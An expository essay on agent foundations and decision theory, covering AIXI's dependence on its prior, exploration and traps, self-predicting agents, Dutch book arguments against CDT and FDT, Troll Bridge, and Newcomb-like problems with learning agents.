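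In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any machine that pays something on average. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets a third of the digits right, although random guessing would get half. One exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward, which succeeds at this prediction task because the threat of losing all later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

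One could try to rule out the dogmatic prior by requiring a natural programming language. Leike and Hutter agree that the prior is unnatural, but they found no satisfactory definition of "natural". One proposal is to require that programs can be translated from a standard language into the new one and back without becoming much longer. By their figures, if the prior leaves a weight of about 0.1 for the ordinary environments, translation in one direction adds only about four bits. Translation in the other direction adds roughly the length of a description of the policy p, which is small if p is a policy like "do nothing". The proposal also requires someone to choose the standard language.

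### Two measures that lose their force

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is, if the class contains all computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy p in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. A short program can produce this history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes p's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than p in that environment, so it does not do at least as well as p in every environment.

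The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is its value averaged over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V(π, ν)

Here w(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν, and V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in ν. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. This is not independent evidence for AIXI, because a policy has maximal intelligence exactly when it maximises expected reward under the prior, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states.

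AIXI can do very badly when scored with a prior other than its own. Whatever prior AIXI uses, another prior gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Under that second prior, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that begins differently scores at least 0.99. Similarly, some prior gives "do nothing" a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

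This is the same trivial, problem-by-problem kind of optimality, except that it depends on priors rather than on beliefs about single actions. AIXI's optimality under its own prior does not establish whether that prior was admissible.

### Exploration and traps

A single departure from p could expose the dogmatic agent's mistake, because any later reward above 0 would rule out the hell environment. This suggests judging agents by a standard that requires them to explore. A policy is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every one of them, the gap between its future value and the best achievable future value shrinks to zero over time. No one can meet this standard by choosing a convenient prior. Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI does not meet it for the class of all computable environments.

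Some agents do meet versions of it. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds periods of exploration to an agent like AIXI, and the gap shrinks to zero on average over time. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove a similar result for an agent that works as follows:

1. It draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights.
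2. It follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover most of the reward it cares about.
3. It updates its weights and draws again.

The expected gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in ten comes from the ordinary environments. Eventually the agent draws one in which the best policy departs from p. The agent then departs from p, and if it receives any reward, it permanently rules out the hell environment.

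If the hell environment is the real one, however, the agent has just ruined itself. It could not have learned this from its experience beforehand, because the two cases look the same to an agent that follows p. This is not a failure under asymptotic optimality, because once the agent is in hell, no action is better than any other and the gap is zero.

Regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with a fully informed one, does count such failures. Suppose that in one environment the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the right door to 0 forever, and that in another environment the doors are swapped. An agent that cannot tell the environments apart risks a loss that grows by 1 at every step. Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable, which means roughly that no mistake is permanent, when they prove that their agent's average regret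 per step goes to zero.

Leike and Hutter had pointed out that an agent can become asymptotically optimal by walking into a trap, and that BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, unless the environment might reward the agent almost perfectly for ever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Every conceivable event therefore either happens eventually or becomes inaccessible. For example, the agent is eventually either destroyed or left unable to cause its own destruction.

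Exploration removes the dependence on the prior, but the agent has only its prior to help it estimate how much harm exploring could do. Whether it is wise to test a belief that an action is fatal depends on how likely the belief is to be true, which the agent has to judge before trying the action.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI is separate from its environment and has no beliefs about its own future choices except through its plans. Recent work studies agents that learn to predict themselves. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent called AIQI that has no model of its environment. Given its history, it directly predicts how much future reward it will receive after each action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. At each step it also has a small probability of acting at random.

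Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's gap eventually stays below any chosen tolerance if the agent explores rarely enough and its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. The second condition is called a grain of truth, and a reflective oracle can satisfy it. In one of their settings, where the tolerance is 0.1 and each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the agent may act at random at most once in a thousand steps. A deterministic policy such as AIXI's can't guarantee a tolerance below a quarter.

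The same form of exploration removes the need for an assumption in an earlier proof about Self-AIXI, an agent that learns a model of its own behaviour as well as of its environment. The proof had to assume that the agent's estimates were already sensible for actions outside its policy. With exploration, the agent tests these estimates.

Traps remain a problem. If one of two actions is always fatal, an agent that acts at random once in a thousand steps has a more than 99% chance of taking it within 10,000 steps. AIQI also has to learn from its own actions. If it learns from a record of another agent's behaviour, it may value each action by how the other agent fared afterwards and settle on a poor policy.

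Agents' beliefs can still be chosen freely when the agents predict themselves, if they do not explore. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agents themselves. They prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which each agent's policy is a best response and nothing that happens contradicts the agent's beliefs. They call this a triviality result and attribute it to beliefs about rewards for actions the agents never take. The result does not hold for ordinary agents in repeated games with known payoffs and visible moves. If those agents treat each other's moves as independent, the only possible outcomes are those of Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies.

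Their version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how a prior can decide the outcome. Two agents care only about the current round. Each begins with a credence α that the other's move always matches its own, and the rest of its prior gives probability d to the other agent defecting for ever. The agents end up cooperating if α is above d / (1 + d) and defecting if it is below. With d = 0.25, the threshold is 0.2. In both cases, the agents see their moves match in every round from then on, so they get no evidence that would lead them to switch.

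When an agent predicts its own actions, even its beliefs about the action it takes can go wrong. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses a variant of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations with a single prior. Each action it takes then counts as evidence about the environment, much as in EDT. In an environment where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1, some sequences of actions keep the agent from ever learning to predict the reward reliably. An adversary picks these actions in the proof, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever pick them itself. Rescaling the agent's predictions so that they sum to 1 solves the problem in deterministic environments.

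### A predictor that rewards the unlikely choice

The dogmatic prior lets us call any policy optimal. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, describes a problem in which an agent must expect its own choice to be bad. He divides the agent into an epistemic system, which holds its credences, and a decision system, which chooses. The epistemic system, which we can think of as observing the decision system, gives every option a positive probability, so that all conditional expectations exist. A choice is counterfactually bad if another option has a higher conditional expectation.

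The decision system picks one of n closed boxes. A predictor knows the observer's credences about which box it will pick. The predictor goes through the boxes in order and puts a reward in the first one whose credence is 1/n or less. There must be such a box, since otherwise the credences would add up to more than 1. The observer knows the rule, so it knows where the reward is and that every other choice is bad. But it gives the good choice a probability of at most 1/n, and therefore gives a bad choice a probability of at least 1 − 1/n.

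With ten boxes, the figures for three sets of credences are:

| Observer's credences | Box with the reward | Probability of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every box | first | 0.90 |
| 0.91 for the first, 0.01 for each of the others | second | 0.99 |
| 0.55 for the second, 0.05 for each of the others | first | 0.95 |

In the second row, the observer might advise the decision system to take the second box. If the observer expected the system to listen, its credence that the system will take that box would rise above 0.1, and the reward would be elsewhere. So the observer cannot expect its advice to be followed, whatever credences it has.

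The theorem limits what the observer can expect, but the agent may still do well. If the decision system in the second row takes the second box, it gets the reward. It could do so in every round as long as the observer kept giving that choice a probability of 0.01, but the observer's predictions would then be badly wrong. If the observer's credences match how often the agent picks each box, the agent wins at most one round in ten. Picking a box at random achieves this, so random choice is as good as any other policy for an agent that predicts itself accurately, even though nine of its ten possible choices are bad.

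Hoang's standard does not condemn choices everywhere. He also considers a Newcomb problem in which the predictor knows more than the observer, estimates the probability that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. Let q be the observer's credence that the agent will take one box, and σ² the variance of the predictor's estimate as the observer sees it. Taking one box is then the better choice if and only if

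σ² / (q(1 − q)) ≥ 1,000 / 1,000,000

For q = 0.5, it is enough that the observer expects the predictor's estimate to differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. If the observer is 99% sure that the agent will take one box and thinks the predictor knows the choice almost for certain, it can be 99% sure that the agent will choose well.

The ten boxes are different because the payoffs depend on the agent's credences as well as its action. This puts the problem outside the class of fair problems in Fallenstein's theorem, where agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Hoang explains that his result does not apply to AIXI because AIXI's environments respond to its actions but not to its credences about those actions. He considers this restriction unrealistic for an agent that others can study.

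Leike and Hutter start with a policy and choose a prior that suits it, so every policy can be called optimal. Hoang's predictor instead starts with the observer's credences and chooses payoffs so that the observer must regard all but one of the choices as bad. Fixing the prior before anyone names a policy would block the first construction but not the second, because the predictor acts after the credences are fixed.

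## Requiring agreement with conditional expectations: the betting argument

The laws of probability did not exclude any of these priors, so a limit on admissible beliefs has to come from a stronger requirement. The strongest proposal of this kind is that an agent's counterfactual expectation for every action should equal its conditional expectation:

C(a) = E(U | A=a)

EDT agents meet this requirement by definition, but CDT and FDT agents can violate it. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist expects to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one, but learning that she was about to take only one would raise her expected winnings. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, argues that a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose expectation for an action it might take differs from its conditional expectation.

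### A bet bought before the choice and sold during it

Demski's argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose it money in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how such bets support the ordinary laws of probability. Suppose that at most one of two horses can win, and that someone has credence 0.3 in each horse winning but only 0.5 that one of them will. She will pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first horse wins, and 30 cents for a similar ticket on the second. She will also sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if either wins. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and she loses 10 cents.

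To illustrate Demski's version, suppose an agent has C(a) = 4, has a conditional expectation of 10 for a, and assigns probability 0.2 to taking a.

1. Immediately before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a bet for a price of 2d, with d = 0.5. If the agent takes a, the bookmaker pays it U − 4, where U is the utility that the original problem yields. If the agent does anything else, the bet pays nothing.
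2. The agent is not yet choosing an action, so it values the bet by its ordinary credences. Given that it takes a, it expects a payment of 10 − 4 = 6. The bet is therefore worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 to it, and it pays 1.
3. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for d = 0.5. Every action now comes in two versions, one with the sale and one without.
4. When the agent considers a, it uses its counterfactual expectation of 4, so it expects the bet to pay 4 − 4 = 0. When it considers any other action, the bet pays nothing. In both cases it prefers the version with the sale.
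5. The agent has paid 1 and got back 0.5, and it no longer holds the bet. It has lost 0.5 whatever it does.

If C(a) is higher than the conditional expectation, the bookmaker offers a bet that pays C(a) − U instead, and the rest of the argument is the same.

The agent values the bet at P(A=a) times the gap between the two expectations, and this limits what the bookmaker can charge. If the probability of a falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the bet is worth only 0.06. The price 2d must then be less than 0.06, and the sure loss d less than 0.03. A bookmaker who bought the bet back for almost nothing could take almost twice as much, but the loss would still shrink in proportion to the probability of the action. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski noted this about an earlier version of the argument and concluded that a difference between the expectations becomes easier to tolerate as the action becomes less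 likely.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the figures for a causal decision theorist depend on how sure she is that she will take both boxes:

| Credence that she will take both | C(opaque box only), dollars | Conditional expectation, dollars | Value of the bet, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 990,000 | 245,000 |
| 95% | 59,000 | 990,000 | 46,550 |
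| 99.9% | 10,980 | 990,000 | 979 |

Once she is certain that she will take both boxes, the bet is worth nothing and the bookmaker cannot exploit her. Her two expectations for that choice then both equal 11,000 dollars. She still disagrees with an evidential decision theorist about taking one box, but no bet can exploit that disagreement.

The argument doesn't depend on where the counterfactual expectations come from, so it applies to FDT too. Suppose the predictor is good but knows no more about the agent's choice than the agent does. The agent's self-knowledge then already accounts for the correlation between its choice and the forecast, and its conditional expectation favours taking both boxes. Demski concludes that the same Dutch book works against an agent that still expects more from taking one box because the predictor has modelled its procedure.

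### What the bookmaker needs

The action must have positive probability. Otherwise, the ratio formula leaves the conditional expectation undefined, and the agent would not pay anything for a bet it is sure will pay nothing. Exploration and several other methods keep every action's probability above zero, but the Dutch book gives an agent no reason to adopt one.

The bets must also leave the probabilities of the actions unchanged. The sale splits action a into two versions, whose probabilities must add up to the original 0.2. Demski argues that the bet should not affect the choice because the agent considers it worthless at the moment of choosing. One critic replied that buying the bet might still change what the agent does, and that the argument would then limit how far the two expectations can differ but not force them to be equal. Demski responded by shrinking the stakes, for example by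 a factor of a thousand, so that they matter less than everything else that bears on the choice. He conceded that this is not fully convincing, and it fails when two actions are exactly tied.

The Dutch book works only against an agent whose counterfactual beliefs about buying the bet are already sensible, and this further assumption matters more for the freedom to choose beliefs. Buying the bet is itself an action, so the agent may have any counterfactual belief about it. If the agent believes that buying would bring disaster, it refuses, loses nothing, and never finds out whether it was right. Demski excludes such beliefs as unreasonable, and remarks that Dutch book arguments usually assume that a bet does not affect what it is about.

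Some critics defend the agent's change of mind by arguing that when it considers a, it has in effect learned that it will take a, and new information can be a good reason to sell a bet. Demski replies that the agent has observed nothing between the two offers and is only supposing that it takes a. Even if this did count as learning, the agent would sell the bet whatever it learned, and it could foresee this when it bought. The bookmaker has no inside information either, since he needs only the agent's two expectations and its probability for a to set up the bets, and the agent knows all three.

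### Mennen's objections

Alex Mennen asked where an agent that always takes the best-looking action could get positive probabilities for several actions. One possible source is exploration, where a random device sometimes makes the agent take a even though its best action is b. The agent buys the bet because of the cases in which the device forces a. If it then chooses b, it gives up nothing by selling the bet, which is worthless in that case. When the device forces a, the bet has value, but the agent makes no choice and so is not guaranteed to sell.

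Mennen also considered an agent that can decide whether to sell after the device has forced a. He argued that this agent would keep the bet, because C(a) is what it expects from choosing a on purpose, which may differ from what it expects when it meant to take b and the device made it take a.

Demski accepts that the exploring agent need not lose money. He directs his criticism at CDT instead, because it is meant to advise every agent, including those that explore, and it would advise this one to accept the losing bets. A causal decision theorist can answer that the agent's real action is its intention, and that a random slip is part of the environment. C(a) then concerns only an intended a, while the conditional expectation also covers an a produced by a slip, so the two can differ without inconsistency.

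Mennen's other possible source of uncertainty is information that arrives before the choice. Suppose the agent will hear a forecast after buying the bet, and that the forecast raises C(a) from 4 to 9. The bet pays U − 4, so the agent now expects to gain 5 and keeps the bet. The bookmaker could instead write the contract using the value of C(a) at the moment of choice. But if the forecast determines what the agent will do, either the agent takes a and the two expectations are equal, or it does not take a and the bet is void. The agent would foresee this and not buy the bet.

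Demski agrees that his argument covers only actions that still have positive probability immediately before the choice. He thinks this includes most realistic cases, because even if an agent's program determines its action, the agent may not have had time to work out what that action is. His model is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Its assignments improve the longer it computes. A bookmaker with limited computing power can inflict small sure losses on the method, but not unlimited ones. By analogy, Demski thinks the two kinds of expectation will converge for actions that repeatedly have a probability well above zero, though he has not proved this.

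### Actions with probability zero

An agent may have a conditional expectation for an action it is certain not to take, for instance if it uses a Popper function. Demski tries to extend the argument to this case by reversing the payments. Suppose again that C(a) = 4 and the conditional expectation is 10, but now a has probability zero. The bookmaker pays the agent 0.5 to accept a contract that gives the agent U − 10 if it takes a. The agent accepts because the contract is fair by its conditional expectation and it is sure the contract will never apply.

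While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to cancel the contract for 1. When the agent considers a, it now expects the contract to cost it 6, so if it took a, it would prefer to pay for the cancellation. That would leave it 0.5 poorer than if it had never met the bookmaker. But it takes some other action, so the contract lapses and it keeps the 0.5. The bookmaker profits only if the agent does what it was certain it wouldn't do, so this is not a Dutch book. Demski still faults the agent for preferring to take a at a needless loss over taking a and keeping a contract it had judged fair.

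### A seller who predicts the buyer

Demski adds bets to existing problems. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, construct a new problem in which a causal decision theorist loses money through ordinary choices. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

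A particular box contains money with probability 0.25 given that the buyer takes it, so the conditional expectation of buying it is 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25 dollars. An evidential decision theorist therefore declines. A causal decision theorist treats the contents as fixed. She knows that at least one box contains money, so her probabilities that each box contains money add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Her counterfactual expectation for buying that box is at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 dollars, so she buys it.

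So far the buyer loses only on average. Suppose that on Monday, after making the prediction, the seller also offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. On Monday, the buyer treats her Tuesday choice as an event to predict. She knows that she will buy a box and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so she pays the 20 cents. This makes her loss certain, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

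The uncertainty that Demski has to assume arises from this problem itself. If the buyer were sure that she would take the first box, she would think that the second contained money with probability at least 0.75, and she would switch. If she were sure that she would decline, both boxes would seem worth buying. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any accuracy above 50% is enough if the seller adjusts the prize. At 55%, for example, a prize of $2.10 per box would be enough. They mention an online program for rock-paper-scissors that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

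Causal decision theorists might reply that a buyer can choose by tossing a coin. The seller could not predict the toss, so the buyer would make money on average. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that CDT never strictly favours tossing a coin, so a buyer who always breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT and still loses. A seller who can see the coin toss could also empty the boxes in response.

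Another reply is that an agent may reasonably evaluate a choice differently at different times. Before a predictor examines her, a causal decision theorist would pay to commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Afterwards she takes both, because she can no longer influence the prediction. EDT leads to similar reversals when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, since seeing the contents changes what the agent's choice is evidence for. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that no such change occurs between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer's view changes only because the choice is now hers to make.

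CDT can also be modified so that the buyer keeps to the plan she would have committed to on Monday. She then avoids the sure loss, but she still buys a box if Tuesday's sale is the only choice she faces. Oesterheld and Conitzer find another modification more promising, in which the buyer has no single probability for what is in each box and judges each option by the least favourable probability she considers possible. She declines both boxes on sale, but she still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

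Wolfgang Schwarz defends CDT against a related Dutch book by Arif Ahmed. In Ahmed's case, you may press a button, which costs you 1 dollar if a predictor foresaw that you would press it and gains you 1 dollar if not. You can then bet that the prediction was right, winning 50 cents if it was and losing 1.50 dollars if it wasn't. If you press and then bet, you lose 50 cents whether or not the predictor foresaw the press. Ahmed argues that CDT recommends doing both if you think it more likely than not that the predictor foresaw it.

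*A dutch book against CDT?* (Schwarz) replies that this credence should change during deliberation. If you settle on not pressing, you become confident that the predictor foresaw this. You then expect to win 50 cents by not pressing and to lose 50 cents by pressing, so the decision is stable. Pressing may be stable too, but Schwarz thinks that a causal decision theorist should choose the best stable state. This reply does not work for Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes, where the buyer has no stable choice. If she is equally inclined towards the two boxes, she still expects to gain 50 cents from either.

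Schwarz also doubts that pressing is stable. Someone who is sure that she will press has to consider what she would do if she did not. If she would still believe that the predictor had foreseen a press, she would refuse the bet and lose nothing, which is better than losing 50 cents. So whether the Dutch book works may depend on what she thinks she would have believed if she had not pressed.

### Troll Bridge

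*Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which it goes wrong to compute the counterfactual expectation from the conditional one, as EDT does, although this seems the simplest way to get the required agreement. An agent can stay where it is, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge. Crossing is worth 10, unless a troll blows up the bridge, which makes it worth −10. The troll does this only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains an earlier form of the problem, without the troll.

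The agent's credences respect logic, so it is certain of everything it can prove. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if its probability of crossing is zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if the expectations are equal. Crossing for the bad reason means crossing because of the chicken rule. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

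1. Suppose that S is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. Because the agent's credences respect proofs, either its probability of crossing is zero or its conditional expectation for crossing is −10, which is worse than staying.
3. So it cannot have crossed because crossing looked better. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
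5. Hence if S is provable, S is true. The agent's logic can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem S is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it stays. This decision doesn't come from weighing a risk, since the agent would also refuse if an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, however unlikely it thought the chicken rule was to apply. Yet if its logic is sound and it gives crossing some positive probability, the rule never applies, and it could apparently have crossed and got 10. The chicken rule, which protects an agent from spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, makes a spurious proof possible here.

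Experience does not necessarily help. In a repeated version, the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore. An agent that uses logical induction may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the reasoning was sane, at least for an agent that acts only on proofs. Such an agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was good, which would imply that its logic was inconsistent, so it should not cross. The reply compares the agent to a chess player, who has to work out what a move leads to without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise she may reject a move as mad when her only reason for thinking so is that she wouldn't make it.

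### Equal expectations from separate sources

The Dutch book suggests that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal, and Troll Bridge suggests that the agent should not derive one from the other. Demski accepts both conclusions in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). His agent holds its counterfactual expectations as separate beliefs. They happen to equal its conditional expectations in the situations it actually faces, but could differ from them in a hypothetical one.

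Suppose that at Troll Bridge the agent has C(cross) = 10 and C(stay) = 0, and chooses by these values. The proof begins by supposing that S is provable. The conditional expectation for crossing would then be −10, but C(cross) could still be 10, so the agent might cross because crossing looked good, and the troll would leave the bridge standing. The third step therefore fails, and Löb's theorem no longer yields S. Without a proof of S, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing can also be 10. The two expectations then agree, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit, and the agent crosses.

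The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that the troll would then punish anyone who did not reason as EDT requires. Since EDT leads an agent to stay put, no one could cross safely, and refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

Demski had not worked out what would make the two expectations agree, since any rule that always forced them to be equal would bring back the proof. He hopes for weaker constraints under which they converge as the agent learns, and a repeated Newcomb problem shows the difficulty. Suppose the small prize is 1 dollar, the large one is 10, and the predictor is perfect. An agent with causal beliefs that is equally likely to take one box or both expects 5 dollars from one and 6 from both. Under a rival hypothesis, the figures are 10 and 1. If the agent takes one box and gets 10, the rival hypothesis was right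 about that action. But the agent now concludes that the box was full and that taking both would have yielded 11, so the rival hypothesis appears badly wrong about the other action. Demski suggests cancelling every prediction about an action the agent does not take, much as a bookmaker refunds a conditional bet when its condition fails. The rival hypothesis would then score better whichever action the agent took. He had not yet found a version of this that also lets the agent cross the bridge.

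### How much freedom remains

Under the requirement, an agent that may well take action a cannot choose C(a) separately from its other credences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Bonanno's payoffs, suppose a player is 90% confident that the two moves will match, whichever she makes. Her conditional expectations are 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. If she treats the other player's move as fixed, she expects 1 more from defecting, so at least one of her counterfactual expectations must violate the requirement. A bookmaker can then exploit her unless she is certain what she will do. Bonanno's cooperator, who believes that the moves would match, can satisfy the requirement. The requirement therefore permits the belief that many game theorists wanted to exclude and rules out the one they wanted instead, at least for a player who accepts the correlation and is unsure of her own move.

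The requirement is much weaker for unlikely actions. If an agent tolerates sure losses of up to 0.05, its two expectations for an action can differ by 0.25 when the action has probability 0.2, and by 5 when it has probability 0.01. If the probability is zero, they can differ by any amount.

Even perfect agreement does not determine what the conditional expectations are. AIXI's dogmatic prior passes the test if the agent's credences about its own actions are independent of its environment, because learning what it will do then gives it no evidence about whether hell awaits. The agent with the two banknotes also passes if it thinks it would take the ten only when the note was worthless. Both of its expectations for the ten are then zero, so it takes the five.

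## Requiring that beliefs be tested

If this agent took the ten even once, it would find out that the note is genuine. A natural further constraint is to make the agent explore by sometimes taking actions that look bad.

### Exploration in the repeated choice

Suppose the agent chooses between the two banknotes once a day. It values each note at the average of what that note has paid so far, and it starts with a false estimate of 0 for the ten. Without intervention, it takes the five every day. Suppose instead that a random device overrides its choice on 2% of days and picks either note with equal probability, so it picks the ten about one day in a hundred. The first time the device picks the ten, the agent gets $10 and raises its estimate to 10. From then on, it takes the ten whenever it is free to choose. The device still makes it take the five about one day in a hundred, so it averages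 $9.95 a day.

A firmly held false belief takes longer to correct. If the agent gives its false estimate as much weight as 20 real trials, its estimate after n trials is 10n / (n + 20), which first exceeds 5 at the 21st trial, after roughly 2,100 days.

An agent that explores at a constant rate keeps losing some reward forever, so designers often let the rate fall. If it falls as 1/t, where t is the number of the day, the agent explores about 14 times on average in the first million days, but the expected number of explorations grows without limit. With probability 1, the agent tries each note infinitely often, although the share of days on which it explores shrinks to zero. If the rate falls as 1/t², the expected number of explorations never exceeds 1.7, and the agent may never try the ten.

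The same arithmetic applies to actions an agent cannot try twice, such as the traps that threaten universal agents. If a schedule gives the agent some chance of never taking a fatal action, it gives the agent the same chance of never trying a harmless action it wrongly fears.

### When an explored action differs from a chosen one

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the best action, the agent infers that the rays have damaged it, and it would pay a significant sum to be reset. If the best action is taking ten dollars, the inferior one is taking five, and a reset costs six, the agent's conditional expectation for the ten is 10 − 6 = 4 dollars, so it takes the five. The agent never divides by zero, because the ten has positive probability, but its conditional expectation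 still reflects what might cause it to take the ten, which has no bearing on what the ten is worth. Soares and Fallenstein therefore think making an agent uncertain about its own action is only a partial remedy.

Exploration can fix this particular case. If cosmic rays make the agent take the ten one time in a billion and a random device makes it do so one time in a hundred, the agent can be nearly sure that the device caused any ten it takes, and that it needs no reset. But the device is also an unusual cause. If payoffs depend on why the agent acted, as they do when a troll blows up the bridge under anyone who explores, the results of exploring are a poor guide to what would happen if the agent chose the action deliberately.

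A trial can mislead in this way without any trolls. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), imagine an experiment in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both. The careful days bring fewer accidents, which outweighs the longer journeys. But if the cars then always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and cut them off. Journeys become much longer than on the careful days of the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

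### Predictors that do not foresee exploration

Bell and colleagues analyse a version of Newcomb's problem with the same structure. The predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes only the opaque box, but not what the agent will do on a given occasion. She puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p, and the transparent box always contains 5.

| p | Average payoff from one box | Average payoff from both | Agent's overall average |
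|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At every value of p, an agent that tries both actions finds that taking both boxes yields 5 more. It therefore takes both boxes more often, p falls, and its overall average falls from 10 towards 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a general result about agents that learn the value of each action from experience. Suppose such an agent's estimates become accurate for every action, it takes the action it rates highest with probability approaching 1, and it settles on a policy. Then every action it takes under that policy is the best available to an agent known to follow that policy. Decision theorists call such a policy ratifiable. In this problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

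The result depends on exploration, because without it the agent's estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. An agent that always takes one box, and wrongly believes that taking both would pay less than 10, can keep earning 10 forever. Its belief is false by the standard of the table, since taking both boxes would have paid 15, but correcting the belief would halve its income.

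Some agents that explore never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever city he predicts the agent will choose, and the agent dies if it meets him. Whenever the agent comes to favour one city, it learns by exploring that the other is safer. The best policy is to choose each city with probability one half, but an agent that takes its favourite action except when exploring never does this.

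The outcome also depends on what the predictor knows about the agent's exploration. If she can foresee the random device's output, the opaque box is full when the agent explores by taking only that box and empty when it explores by taking both. The agent then learns from exploring to take one box.

The agent may also know more than the predictor. In Gary Drescher's problem Agent Simulates Predictor, which Vladimir Slepnev presented in *Example decision theory problem* (2011), the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's program and learn what is in the opaque box before it chooses. Whatever the opaque box contains, the two boxes together hold 1,000 dollars more, so the agent takes both. The predictor cannot run the agent's program, but she can prove that an agent of this kind takes both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty. The extra computing power appears to have cost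 the agent a million dollars. Exploration would only confirm its choice, because once it knows the contents, taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more in every trial than taking the opaque box alone.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents two formal versions with opposite results. Both use Peano arithmetic (PA) and the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), a stronger system that proves PA is sound. Like the modal agent in Fallenstein's theorem, the agent searches from the best outcome down, starting here with $1,001,000.

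In one version, the agent searches all PA proofs, and the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length. If the opaque box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000, so the agent takes both. If it is empty, the highest payoff the agent can prove is 1,000, from taking both, so it again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both in either case, so the predictor leaves the box empty. In the other version, the agent and the predictor swap proof systems. ZFC then has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box yields a million, but not that any action yields more, so it takes one box and gets the million.

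The agent in the losing version cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. One commenter on the post suggests that taking both boxes may be right for an agent that doesn't know whether its predictor reasons soundly.

### Exploration that vanishes in the limit

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* proposes a form of EDT that gets some of the benefit of exploration without exploring. Taylor observed that any chance of taking the ten, however small, would correct the agent's false belief about it. If the agent takes the ten with probability δ > 0, and nothing else about the problem changes, its conditional expectation for the ten is 10. When δ is zero the expectation is undefined, so Taylor's agent uses the limit of the expectation as δ approaches zero.

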